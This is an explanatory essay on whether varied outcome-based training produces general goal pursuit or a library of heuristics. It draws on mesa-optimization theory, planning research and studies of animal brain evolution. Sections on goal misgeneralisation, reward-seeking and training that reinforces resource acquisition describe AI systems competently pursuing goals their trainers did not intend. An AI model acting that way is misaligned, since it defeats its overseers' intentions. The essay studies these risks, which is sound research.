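# How Varied Must Outcome-Based Training Be to Produce General Goal Pursuit?

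## What separates general steering from a collection of task-specific tricks?

Outcome-based training scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system on the result it achieves, not the steps it takes. A chess program can learn this way from wins and losses alone, and a language model that writes code can learn from whether its programs pass a set of tests. Such training can produce either a general ability to bring about outcomes that carries over to unfamiliar kinds of problems, or a collection of tricks that each fit one kind of problem. Both would earn high scores during training. Which one a system learns probably depends on how varied its training tasks were, and how much variety is needed to produce the general ability is an open question.

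### Training on results

Most outcome-based training uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training systems to make a series of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the set-up as a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment is the setting for the agent's tasks, including the rules, observations, available actions and grader. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation, along with a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to try to maximize the expected total reward, R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …, where s is the situation at each step, a is the action the policy chose there, and R is the reward function. In current systems the policy is usually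 a neural network, and each update changes its numerical weights.

The same loop can reward results or steps. If it rewards only results, an unsound method that happens to reach the right answer earns as much as a sound one. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school maths problems. A model that learned only from whether its final number was correct got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model that learned by imitating full human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions that reached the right number, human raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's, though the raters disagreed often enough to make these figures rough.

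The Chinese company DeepSeek used a grader of this kind for its language model R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fixed rules that checked the model's answers to maths problems against known answers and ran its code on test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, covered the format of the output, and neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in ten office buildings. In each one, the robot starts at the loading dock with a parcel and earns a reward of 1 if the parcel reaches the mail room and 0 otherwise. After enough practice, it succeeds nearly every time in all ten.

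At least two very different policies could have produced that record. One robot might have learned a rule for each building, such as turning left at the fire extinguisher and following the blue carpet to the second door. Another might keep track of where it is and where the mail room is, and take whichever open route brings it closer. Both get the same score, but they behave differently when someone parks a trolley across the blue carpet, moves the robot to an eleventh building, or wants the parcel delivered to a laboratory on the third floor.

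The rules about carpets and fire extinguishers are task-specific heuristics, which are learned rules that work in one family of tasks because of regularities specific to it. A library of heuristics is a large set of these rules plus some way of choosing among them, which here means recognising the building. The robot that finds its own route has some degree of general steering, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes in unfamiliar situations by adjusting its actions to the obstacles it meets.

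These definitions concern a system's behaviour and don't specify the mechanism that produces it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a comparison with engines, where a rocket engine and a hamster wheel both count because of what they do, although their insides have very little in common. The page's example of steering is the chess program Stockfish, which brings the board to checkmate whatever its human opponent plays. Stockfish could not deliver a parcel, so a system can be skilled at steering within a narrow range. Range also comes in degrees, and a robot that copes with any office building but with no hospital has an intermediate range. General steering might come from inner search, a process inside the trained system that compares possible actions by their expected consequences, or from something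 else.

### Three tests

The eleventh building is a held-out environment, which the trainers use only to test transfer. Transfer means improvement on one task or environment caused by training on another, so the fair comparison is between the trained robot and an untrained one in the same new building. Researchers often also report a generalisation gap, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as the average reward in the training environments minus the average reward in the test environments. The gap can mislead on its own, because a robot that wanders at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero. This is one reason Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at test performance first.

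The robot can fairly spend its first minutes in the building finding out where the corridors lead, as long as the network's weights don't change. Solving a new task this way, from information in the input, is called in-context learning, and a general system would be expected to do some of it. It matters more how much the building differs from the training buildings. If one architect designed all eleven, the fire extinguisher may hang in the same place, and rules learned in the other ten may still work. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test setting: those inside the range of the training settings, those outside it, and a middle group that combines familiar features in unfamiliar ways, such as the carpet of one building with the staircase of another.

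Sending the robot to the laboratory tests whether it can pursue a goal that nobody rewarded in training. To do this, the robot needs a policy that takes the goal as an input. Such a policy has the form π(a | s, g), a rule that picks an action a given the situation s and a goal g, which Murphy notes is also called a universal policy. The robot from the ten buildings may have only π(a | s). Kirk and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which can make different journeys only if the policy has access to the destination. A robot with no input for an address will fail this test however well it navigates, so failure doesn't by itself show that the robot has learned only task-specific tricks.

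The trolley tests recovery. A robot that replays a stored route will push against the trolley or stop, while a robot that steers will back up and go round. One success is weak evidence of general steering, because "when blocked, turn round and take the next left" is itself a heuristic and would get a robot past many trolleys. A useful test needs obstacles that call for different responses, such as a locked door in one run and a lift out of service in the next. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for judging agents, treats goal execution, resilience and adaptation as distinct components of goal-directed behaviour. A robot with only goal execution could deliver reliably until something went wrong.

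The three tests count how often a system reaches a destination named in advance, and that count does not depend on what one thinks goals are. Whether the system has goals at all is harder to establish. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a formal measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict what the system does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with that measure and related problems with methods that look inside the system, and concludes that goal-directedness has no objective measure. The three tests still require judgement, because the tester chooses the buildings, destinations and obstacles, and two careful testers could disagree about whether a given set of results amounts to *general* steering.

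### Kinds of variety

If the robot fails, the obvious remedy is more varied training. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the usual argument that a wider distribution of experiences forces agents to learn robust behaviour, while a single environment would let them overfit. But trainers can widen the distribution in several ways, which are not interchangeable.

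Developers can vary the instances, or concrete cases, of one task by giving a delivery robot a different parcel or starting point. They can vary the goals, so that the robot delivers to the laboratory on Monday and to the canteen on Tuesday. They can vary the rules of the environment, with doors that lock at six or floors on which the wheels slip. They can also add whole domains, so that the same system books couriers and writes the delivery reports. A task here is a kind of problem with its own success criterion, so a new destination makes a new task, but a new parcel does not.

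Reinforcement learning formally distinguishes changing goals from changing rules. *Contextualize Me* (2022) explains that when only the goal varies, the reward function changes but the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions, stay the same. Both kinds of change were less common than new instances in the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued. Of these, 42 varied the starting state and 29 varied what the agent sees, while 20 varied the reward and 19 varied the dynamics. Much of the reason is that rearranging or repainting objects in a simulator is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics, and varying the reward requires some way of conveying the goal to the agent. The framework behind the catalogue holds the set of available actions fixed, so it doesn't cover adding whole domains, such as one where the agent controls a keyboard instead of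 wheels.

The number of tasks can overstate any of these kinds of variety. Suppose the mail room is at the end of the right-hand corridor in all ten buildings. The single rule "keep right" then works in all ten, and it would work in a thousand more with the same plan. Effective breadth is the number of different policies a training set requires, which here is one. Three buildings with mail rooms in different places could require more. This measure is rough, because a single policy that plans routes would also work in every building. The count makes sense only for simple policies, which react to landmarks without working out a path, and deciding which policies count as simple takes judgement.

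Features that always occur together also lower effective breadth. If the robot only ever carries heavy parcels in buildings with lifts, nothing in its training shows that weight and lifts can vary separately. Kirk and colleagues expect every form of generalisation to become harder when training links two factors this tightly. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, think that a wider range of tasks would remove many, but not all, accidental links between reward and features of the environment. Their example is acquiring resources, which helps with so many real tasks that even very broad training might keep reinforcing it until the system pursues resources as a goal.

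### Three possible products of training

Even if the robot does well in new buildings and gets round every obstacle, we still don't know where it will go. The online essay *Steering systems* separates how well a system steers from what it steers towards, and the *If Anyone Builds It* page gives the example that an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

Outcome-based training could therefore produce any of three things. The first is a library of heuristics, which fails once the regularities behind its rules are gone. The second is a general capacity that serves whatever goal it is given, so a delivery robot with this capacity takes a parcel to whatever address it receives. The third is a general capacity tied to one fixed goal. A robot with this capacity finds its way through unknown buildings and around trolleys, but takes every parcel to the mail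 room, even those addressed to the laboratory.

A robot's ability to pursue any goal it is given is not evidence that it has a fixed goal. For example, a robot that delivers to every address on request has shown skill, but not where it would go without a request. To find a fixed goal, testers have to look at cases with no instruction, or cases where the instruction and the suspected goal would send the robot to different places.

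Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the one its trainers meant to reward only during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through a new environment. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a device that runs an unoptimised policy. The case counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must have been capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, so the mail-room robot qualifies only if it could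 have found the laboratory.

Langosco and colleagues stress that optimising a model for one objective does not guarantee that the model learns to pursue that objective rather than a proxy for it. The proxy could even be the score itself, in which case the system is reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions by reasoning about what the grader or the training process will reward. Textbook language can hide the possibility that a model learns a proxy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that a reward signal defines the goal of the agent, which is correct about the goal the trainers set but not necessarily about the one the model learns.

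Better steering also doesn't correct a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has two learned parts, one that predicts what actions lead to and one that scores the predicted results. Better predictions would normally make the policy fail less often in new situations, but if the scoring part has a systematic bias, they also make the policy better at reaching the wrong result. For example, a better map would help the mail-room robot take the laboratory's parcels to the mail room sooner.

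### Why the distinction matters

Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI differ in which of these products they require. On the *If Anyone Builds It* page, "artificial intelligence" in the book's argument means "artificial prediction and steering", not artificial consciousness. An argument in those terms requires only that a system be disposed to achieve outcomes, whatever its inner life, so it would apply to any machinery with that disposition, perhaps even a large enough lookup table. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu, 2024) likewise calls coherent, goal-directed behaviour a key prerequisite for a system to pursue unintended goals.

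Ngo and colleagues set a stricter standard. They are concerned with policies that represent possible outcomes internally, predict which plans would lead to them, and consistently choose actions that favour some of those outcomes over others across a wide range of contexts. A robot that goes to whatever address it is given does not yet fit that description in the worrying sense, because the outcomes it favours change with each address. If training produces only a collection of heuristics, both arguments are much weaker outside the situations those heuristics cover.

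## Why might more varied tasks select a general procedure?

Training keeps whatever raises the score, so a general procedure will emerge only if it earns more reward than the tricks the same training could have produced instead. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known argument that variety favours the general procedure. They ask when training will produce inner search, which they call mesa-optimisation. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it doesn't count. An argument for inner search supports general goal pursuit only to the extent that the search works in unfamiliar situations.

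### Dividing a training budget

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation power in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. If only one policy in 1,024 does a job acceptably, finding an acceptable one takes ten bits. They hypothesise that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, but the optimisation can happen during training or afterwards. The learning algorithm can tune a rule for each building until the delivery robot gets through, or it can produce a robot that plans its own route when it arrives.

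Their model of this choice has four quantities:

- N is the number of instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the optimisation power of the learning algorithm, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimisation power that the trained system applies to whatever instance it faces.
- f(x) is the number of bits the learning algorithm must spend to produce a system capable of x bits of search.

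After paying for search, the learning algorithm has P − f(x) bits left for tuning heuristics. It has to spread these over all N instances, so each gets (P − f(x))/N. The trained system can direct all of its own search at the instance in front of it, so search contributes the full x every time. The total for each instance is

(P − f(x))/N + x

where f(x) cannot exceed P. The paper assumes that training will settle on the x that makes this total largest.

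To find that x, consider adding one small unit of search. This takes f′(x) units of training, which leaves f′(x)/N less for tuning each instance, but every instance gains one unit from the added search. Adding search therefore helps as long as f′(x) is less than N. The best x satisfies f′(x) = N, provided that each extra unit of search takes more training than the last and that the budget can cover it. A larger N justifies devoting more training to search because more instances benefit from it.

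The paper does not specify f. As an illustration, let f(x) = 10x² and P = 2000. Then f′(x) = 20x, and the best x is N/20 until P is used up.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Training spent on search, f(x) | Tuning bits per instance | Total bits per instance | Total with heuristics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 100.5 | 100 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 14.1 | 2,000 | 0 | 14.1 | 1 |

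With 20 instances, search raises the total only from 100 bits to 100.5. With 200, half the budget goes into search and the total rises from 10 bits to 15, enough to pick out one policy in about 33,000 rather than one in about 1,000. With 2,000, the condition f′(x) = N would require 100 bits of search, which would take 100,000 bits of training, more than the budget allows. The budget becomes the limit at an N of about 283, and above that all of it goes into search.

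The total also falls from row to row. In this model, variety leaves so little tuning for each instance that search becomes the best remaining use of the training, but variety doesn't make the system better at any particular instance.

### When the instances are alike

N counts only instances that need completely different policies, and real tasks rarely differ that much. Suppose a company trains its robot in 2,000 buildings designed by 20 architects, and one rule works in all the buildings by the same architect. N is then 20, the best x drops back to 1, and the incentive to search nearly disappears. If "keep right" works in every building, N is 1 and search adds a fortieth of a bit to 2,000 bits. N is therefore close to what the previous section called effective breadth, and it is just as hard to measure. Hubinger and colleagues admit their definition is vague, because one environment might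 keep its high-level features and randomise the details while another has two very different categories, each made up of similar cases, and it is unclear which has the larger N.

A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, suggested that language models already contradict the assumption that adding tasks adds policies. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text.

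The result also requires f to stay the same as N grows. The paper justifies this on the grounds that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in every environment. Another commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* objected that efficient search relies on built-in knowledge of the domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if its links all run one way and never form a loop, so a search procedure that exploits this needs far less computation. A co-author of the paper replied that environments probably differ more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard it is to supply, but the commenter strongly held the opposite view.

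This disagreement matters because the argument from variety needs a search procedure that training can build once and use widely. Suppose instead that the optimization needed to produce search grows in proportion to the number of instances, so that f(x) = Nx²/2, which equals the earlier 10x² when N is 20. The condition f′(x) = N then gives x = 1 for every N, and search adds the same half a bit whether there are 20 instances or 2,000.

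### Short programs

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on N. Learning algorithms tend to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can be a compressed version of a complicated policy. The route through a maze with 1,000 junctions, each offering a left and a right turn, can take 1,000 bits to describe turn by turn. A program that finds a path through any maze is short, and its length doesn't grow with the size of the maze. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver even though the robot only saw one maze.

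They expect this effect to be strongest where details vary a lot but high-level features stay the same. Go, chess and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but tree search guided by heuristics does well in all of them. Random noise has no such features, so a classifier trained on it would gain nothing from compression. Shared structure can favour search or count against it, depending on what the instances share. Chess positions share the same rules but have different best moves, which favours a general procedure. If the mail room is always on the right, the rule "keep right" works in every building and is shorter than any route planner.

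A general procedure need not involve search, either. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an online essay on when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like mechanism, gives the example of keeping to the left wall, which solves every maze without loops. A robot that followed this rule would pass a test on thousands of new mazes of this kind without comparing two routes. The essay outlines conditions meant to rule out such shortcuts. Roughly, one would run every policy in a diverse class of environments, discard the policies that perform badly or take too long to describe, and show that the remaining ones contain a model of the world, a planner and a representation of values. The limit on description length is meant to exclude giant lookup tables, which need a row for every possible sequence of observations. The essay's definitions are still too loose for the idea to count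 as a conjecture.

Even where a searching policy would score best, training might not find it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, makes small local improvements, so it needs a path along which performance rises fairly steadily. A partly built search algorithm may not improve performance. In the budget model, training would have to use a fixed number of bits before it could add the first bit of search. If that number were 500 in the example above, search would lower the total at N = 20 and raise it only once N passed about 141. The network must also be large enough to represent a search algorithm. A larger network can represent more algorithms, but it is under less pressure to compress them.

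### The cost of running a search

The budget model counts the effort of building a search procedure but not the effort of running it, apart from a footnote saying that limited computing power puts some ceiling on x. Elsewhere in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues do consider running time. They expect a penalty on a program's length to favour inner search. They expect a penalty on its running time to disfavour inner search, because the learning algorithm would then do more of the work in advance and store the results as heuristics.

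A 2022 forum post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, turns this into a general objection to the compression argument. The shortest program for a job is often very slow. The post's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, and even ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is valuable, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each output. The post's hypothetical network has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Resources used to compare candidate plans can't be used to run a better set of heuristics, so the best use of them might be what the post calls a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

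The objection also holds only if gradient descent favours short programs too weakly to make up for the disadvantage, which the post's author and readers debated without settling. The author holds that training favours weights with a small total magnitude, which is a different kind of simplicity from a short description. One reader replied that a simple behaviour is produced by a larger share of the possible weight settings than a complex one, so training that starts from a random setting is more likely to end up with a simple behaviour. The author answered that this needs further assumptions, since a network that is just one large table of numbers generally has no description shorter than the table.

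The post allows exceptions for animal evolution, where genes have to specify a brain in compressed form, and for any domain with few regularities to exploit. Its example of such a domain is randomised mazes, but these would need loops or a reward for short routes, because otherwise an agent could solve them by always following the left wall. A game from the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* is a clearer example. The player starts with a random string of characters and takes ten turns. On each turn, the player adds an A or a B to the end, and a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed but practically unpredictable way, replaces the string with a new one. The player wins if the first binary digit of the final string is 1. Rules of thumb should do no better than a coin toss, but a player that computes the outcomes of three different sequences of moves has about a seven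 in eight chance of finding a winning one. The commenter who had argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance replied that the claim was about realistic tasks, but admitted to having no definition of "realistic".

The objection also applies only to search, which *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* defines as evaluating many candidates and returning the best. The post leaves open that training could produce other goal-directed mechanisms, such as one that works like a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference. A network could therefore do a good deal of general steering with very little search of this kind.

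### Generating heuristics on demand

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses "search" more broadly. He defines a general search process as one that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. He considers trying every option the crudest way to do this, while more efficient methods narrow down where to look. If these methods are also general, a network can use both search and heuristics, because the search procedure can produce the heuristics it needs.

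His main example is problem relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using the answer as a guide to the original. For example, a robot crossing a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to quickly estimate which junctions look promising. A standard search algorithm such as A* can then explore those junctions first. The estimate works for any starting point and destination, so it depends on the environment but not on the goal.

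Planning software has used this technique for decades. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a program that estimates its distance from a goal by assuming that actions never undo anything. In this simplified version of a delivery problem, a robot that drives to the lift is also still at the loading dock, so it never has to drive back. FF was the most successful automatic planner at a competition in 2000, and it did not rely on a person to supply heuristics for each domain.

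The technique can take a lot of computation, which lends some support to the objection. As *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) explains, solving even the relaxed problem optimally usually takes too much computation, so practical planners relax it further and accept a rougher estimate. On 203 test tasks, *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) compared how far each general heuristic narrowed the search with how many evaluations it could make per second. Among the best heuristics, those that gave better guidance took longer to compute. These planners show that general heuristic generators exist and are useful, but because people wrote them, they don't show that gradient descent would find one.

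Wentworth also argues that search is recursive. A plan for delivering a parcel includes the smaller problem of getting through a locked door, and the same procedure can work on both. Each new use makes the procedure more valuable without making it longer. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* now lists both replies among its caveats.

*Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, another online essay, goes further and argues that a complex world requires many separate models, each with its own strategies, so at some point it becomes more computationally efficient to have one procedure for building and using models. This seems right about storage, since a library of heuristics takes up more of the network as tasks multiply. It is less obviously right about running time, because a large network can store many rules and use only a few at once. Networks with plenty of room for rules and few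 steps per output therefore favour heuristics. This advantage shrinks if the system can save intermediate results and continue working on them, which Hubinger and colleagues list as a factor in favour of inner search. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do this, so a limit of 50 steps per word no longer limits the whole answer to 50 steps.

### What varied goals require an agent to know

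Search depends on accurate predictions. A route planner that wrongly expects the lift to work will choose bad routes, and it can't relax constraints without some knowledge of them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that competence at a sufficiently varied set of goals requires this kind of knowledge. The proof applies to an agent that is given a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

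The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door opens with some unknown probability p each time the robot pushes it. The robot can either beep and then have the door open at most 70 times in its next 100 pushes, or flash a light and have the door open more than 70 times. A competent robot will usually pick whichever outcome is more likely. By changing the threshold and watching where the robot switches from flashing to beeping, an observer can estimate p from the robot's choices alone. The error in the estimate is at most

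√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

so for p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1 it is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001. The proof needs only n suitably chosen goals, so a small set of tasks can be enough if the tasks are the right ones. The length of the goals matters too. An agent whose goals all concern the very next step can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

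The original theorem covers agents that see the whole environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and shows that a smaller class of goals suffices, although estimates from randomised agents are less accurate.

The theorem supports the case for a general procedure because it shows that a policy must encode how its environment works to achieve varied, multi-step goals. It does not show that the policy plans with this information, as Richens and colleagues say, and a library of heuristics that handled all the goals would encode it too. The theorem also concerns new goals in one fixed environment. Richens and colleagues combine it with earlier work by two of them and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge, including which variables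 cause which. An agent may therefore learn things from varied environment rules that it could not learn from varied goals alone.

### Diverging predictions

If the compute objection is right, a network of fixed size that trains on more and more tasks should mostly accumulate heuristics. Each new kind of task should need about as much extra training as the last, except where existing heuristics happen to fit. The delivery robot would be good at reaching addresses that appeared often in training and poor at reaching rare ones, even in buildings it knew well. Search would appear mainly in domains like the hash game, where no method that uses less compute works.

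Wentworth's view suggests that each new task should require less extra training once a system has learned a general procedure. A robot that had learned a building's layout should be able to reach nearly any address in it, because its heuristics would describe the building rather than a particular destination. Its success on difficult routes should also depend heavily on how much computation it could do before moving. A robot running stored rules would gain little from extra computation time. But a long sequence of rules can also take many steps to run, so a benefit from more time is only moderate evidence of search.

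## Did variable environments select for general intelligence in animals?

Natural selection, like outcome-based training, depends on results and not on how an organism achieves them. A bird that survives the winter can breed in spring whether it found its food by instinct or by planning. Selection has also produced at least one species, humans, that can pursue goals fairly generally, including in places where none of their ancestors lived. Biologists disagree about whether variable environments caused this ability to evolve.

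### Hypotheses about variability

The anthropologist Richard Potts proposed the variability selection hypothesis in the 1990s. He argued that swings in climate grew larger over time, so traits suited to one habitat kept losing their advantage and selection favoured flexibility instead. Earlier accounts tied human evolution to a particular habitat, often the savannah, but Potts's hypothesis is about how fast habitats were changing, as *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* explains.

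Potts and a colleague identified eight periods of high environmental variability in the past five million years. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, a drilling project linked a sharp rise in variability 400,000 to 320,000 years ago to the change from Acheulean tools, such as large hand-axes, to those of the Middle Stone Age. *Through Time and Across Traits* accepts this correlation but notes that it comes from one well-dated site. Later changes in human behaviour, including the beginning of farming, also fall outside the eight periods.

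The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed more generally, in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), that the function of cognition is to help organisms deal with complex environments. He called this the environmental complexity thesis, and by complexity he meant the variety of states an environment can be in. Variety matters only if it affects what the organism should do. For example, differences in rock colour don't matter for an animal that behaves the same way on every rock. Effective breadth makes a similar distinction for training tasks.

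### When learning beats a fixed response

In a 1991 model, the behavioural ecologist David Stephens distinguished change between generations from change within a lifetime. If the environment never changes, an inherited response works as well as a learned one and avoids the drawbacks of learning. If it changes so quickly that past experience doesn't help predict current conditions, learning is useless. Learning has the greatest advantage when conditions differ between generations but are fairly predictable within each lifetime.

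A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose an animal chooses between two foods, one of which is poisonous. One food is safe with probability f, which is at least a half, and an animal that always eats it succeeds that often. An animal that learns from early experience succeeds with probability r, the chance that the experience is still correct when it chooses. If learning has a cost c, measured in the same units, it wins when

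r − c > f

With f = 0.5, r = 0.9 and c = 0.1, learning scores 0.8 and the fixed response scores 0.5. If one food is safe 95% of the time, the fixed response scores higher. It also scores higher if f is 0.5 but r is only 0.55, because learning then scores 0.45. In that case the environment is highly variable, but experience is too unreliable for the benefit of learning to exceed c.

Dunlap and Stephens tested this idea on fruit flies in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). The flies sampled two egg-laying surfaces, one of which contained bitter quinine, and later chose where to lay. The experimenters controlled which eggs started the next generation, so they could set how often the same surface was the right choice and how reliably the bitter taste identified the wrong one. After 30 generations, the combination of these two factors determined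 whether the flies had evolved to learn or to rely on a fixed preference, as the model predicted. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of living species, because the experimenters controlled the variability. Such tests are still scarce, and Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (2019) that models differ markedly in what they mean by change.

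The length of climate cycles creates a difficulty for Potts's hypothesis. A 20,000-year cycle spans about 800 human generations, so a population might adapt genetically without anyone needing to learn more. Slow swings could still favour flexibility by wiping out populations that lacked it, even if that flexibility first evolved for some other reason. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* separates this long-term process from short-term adaptation to challenges within a lifetime or a few generations.

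### Brain size in birds

Much of the comparative evidence concerns the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which proposes that large brains evolved because flexible behaviour helps animals survive environmental change. Biologists usually measure relative brain size, or how large an animal's brain is for its body size. This is an indirect measure of cognition, though it correlates with how often birds invent new behaviours.

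Birds that people have released outside their native ranges provide a test of how species cope with unfamiliar places. Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005) analysed more than 600 introductions and found that species with larger brains relative to their body size were more likely to establish themselves. *Smart Moves* found the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food was too scarce to support a large brain.

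Other tests found no such advantage. In *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, brain size did not predict which parrots began breeding in the United States (p = 0.341), but time since introduction did. *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds* (Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe, 2015) compared 93 sites in Oslo with nearby forest and farmland, and found that the birds seen most often in the city were those common outside it.

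In *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017) tested whether larger brains help birds in variable environments and whether they evolved there. For the first question, they used yearly counts of 126 North American land bird species. Populations of large-brained species stayed fairly steady everywhere, while those of small-brained species fluctuated more in more variable environments. The full model, which also included traits such as lifespan and migration, explained 22% of the variation in stability.

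For the second question, they reconstructed the evolution of 1,288 non-migratory bird species. Large brains were generally no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, but large-brained lineages were more likely to move into variable habitats. Parrots and hornbills, for example, evolved large brains apparently without exposure to especially variable climates. But the climate data may not reflect other kinds of variability, such as changes in which trees are in fruit, which many of these birds have to track.

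*Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) reached a more favourable conclusion from 1,217 species. Resident birds in more variable environments had larger brains relative to their body size. The evolutionary reconstructions were consistent with brains growing after birds moved to seasonal regions, but the analysis could not rule out that large brains came first. Environmental variation accounted for only 4% of the differences in brain size overall, though body size accounted for most of the rest. Environmental variation accounted for 19% of the differences among woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% among owls.

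Some evidence from islands supports the opposite order to the one Fristoe and colleagues found. The review *How to behave when marooned* lists a comparison of more than 1,900 bird species in which island species had larger brains, and another of 40 crow and raven species in which brain size did not predict the ability to colonise islands. If large-brained birds are no better at reaching islands, their brains may have grown after they arrived. But one family of birds is a narrow basis for that inference. Overall, the evidence that larger brains help birds cope with variability is stronger than the evidence that variability caused larger brains to evolve.

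### Seasonality, diet and social life in primates

Studies of primates give less support to the hypothesis. *Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* (2015) found no correlation between relative brain size and the seasonality of a species' habitat, either across primates as a whole or within any of the three large groups tested. One early analysis linked more frequent innovation to variable climates, but *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity* reports that a replication with more species did not confirm the link. Sayol and colleagues suggest that most primates live in tropical climates too mild for a clear test. Large-brained primates in seasonal places may also change their diet or behaviour to get enough food all year.

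Diet and social life are the main rival explanations. Finding ripe fruit, for example, may require remembering many trees and when each one bears. According to the social brain hypothesis, large brains evolved to keep track of allies and competitors. Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?* reports that the anthropologist Alex DeCasien and her colleagues compared these explanations and concluded that diet matters more to a primate species' brain size than sociality does. Still, DeCasien thinks that foraging, social structures and cognition probably evolved together. In birds, Sayol and colleagues found no association between relative brain size and three measures of social life, but they warn that these may have missed important parts of it.

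These rival explanations don't contradict Godfrey-Smith's thesis, because scattered fruit and unpredictable companions also make an environment complex. But the thesis becomes hard to test if every challenge counts as variability. Fristoe and colleagues make a similar criticism of broad versions of the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which can attribute problem solving, long-term memory and spatial awareness to a single evolutionary pressure.

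### Coping without a large brain

Some animals survive in extremely variable environments with very small brains. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (Fristoe and Botero, 2019) examined 1,280 resident bird species. In regions with harsh winters and unpredictable temperatures, very large and very small brains relative to body size were both more common than expected by chance, and intermediate sizes were almost absent.

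Grouse are an example of the small-brained strategy. Buds, twigs and conifer needles are available all winter, so a bird that can digest them doesn't need to look for new food when the weather changes. Digesting them requires a large gut, which, like a large brain, uses a lot of energy. Small-brained birds in these regions also tend to have large bodies and many offspring, so they can endure bad seasons or recover from them. The grouse's gut is a fixed trait that works across many conditions, much as the rule "keep to the left wall" works in many mazes.

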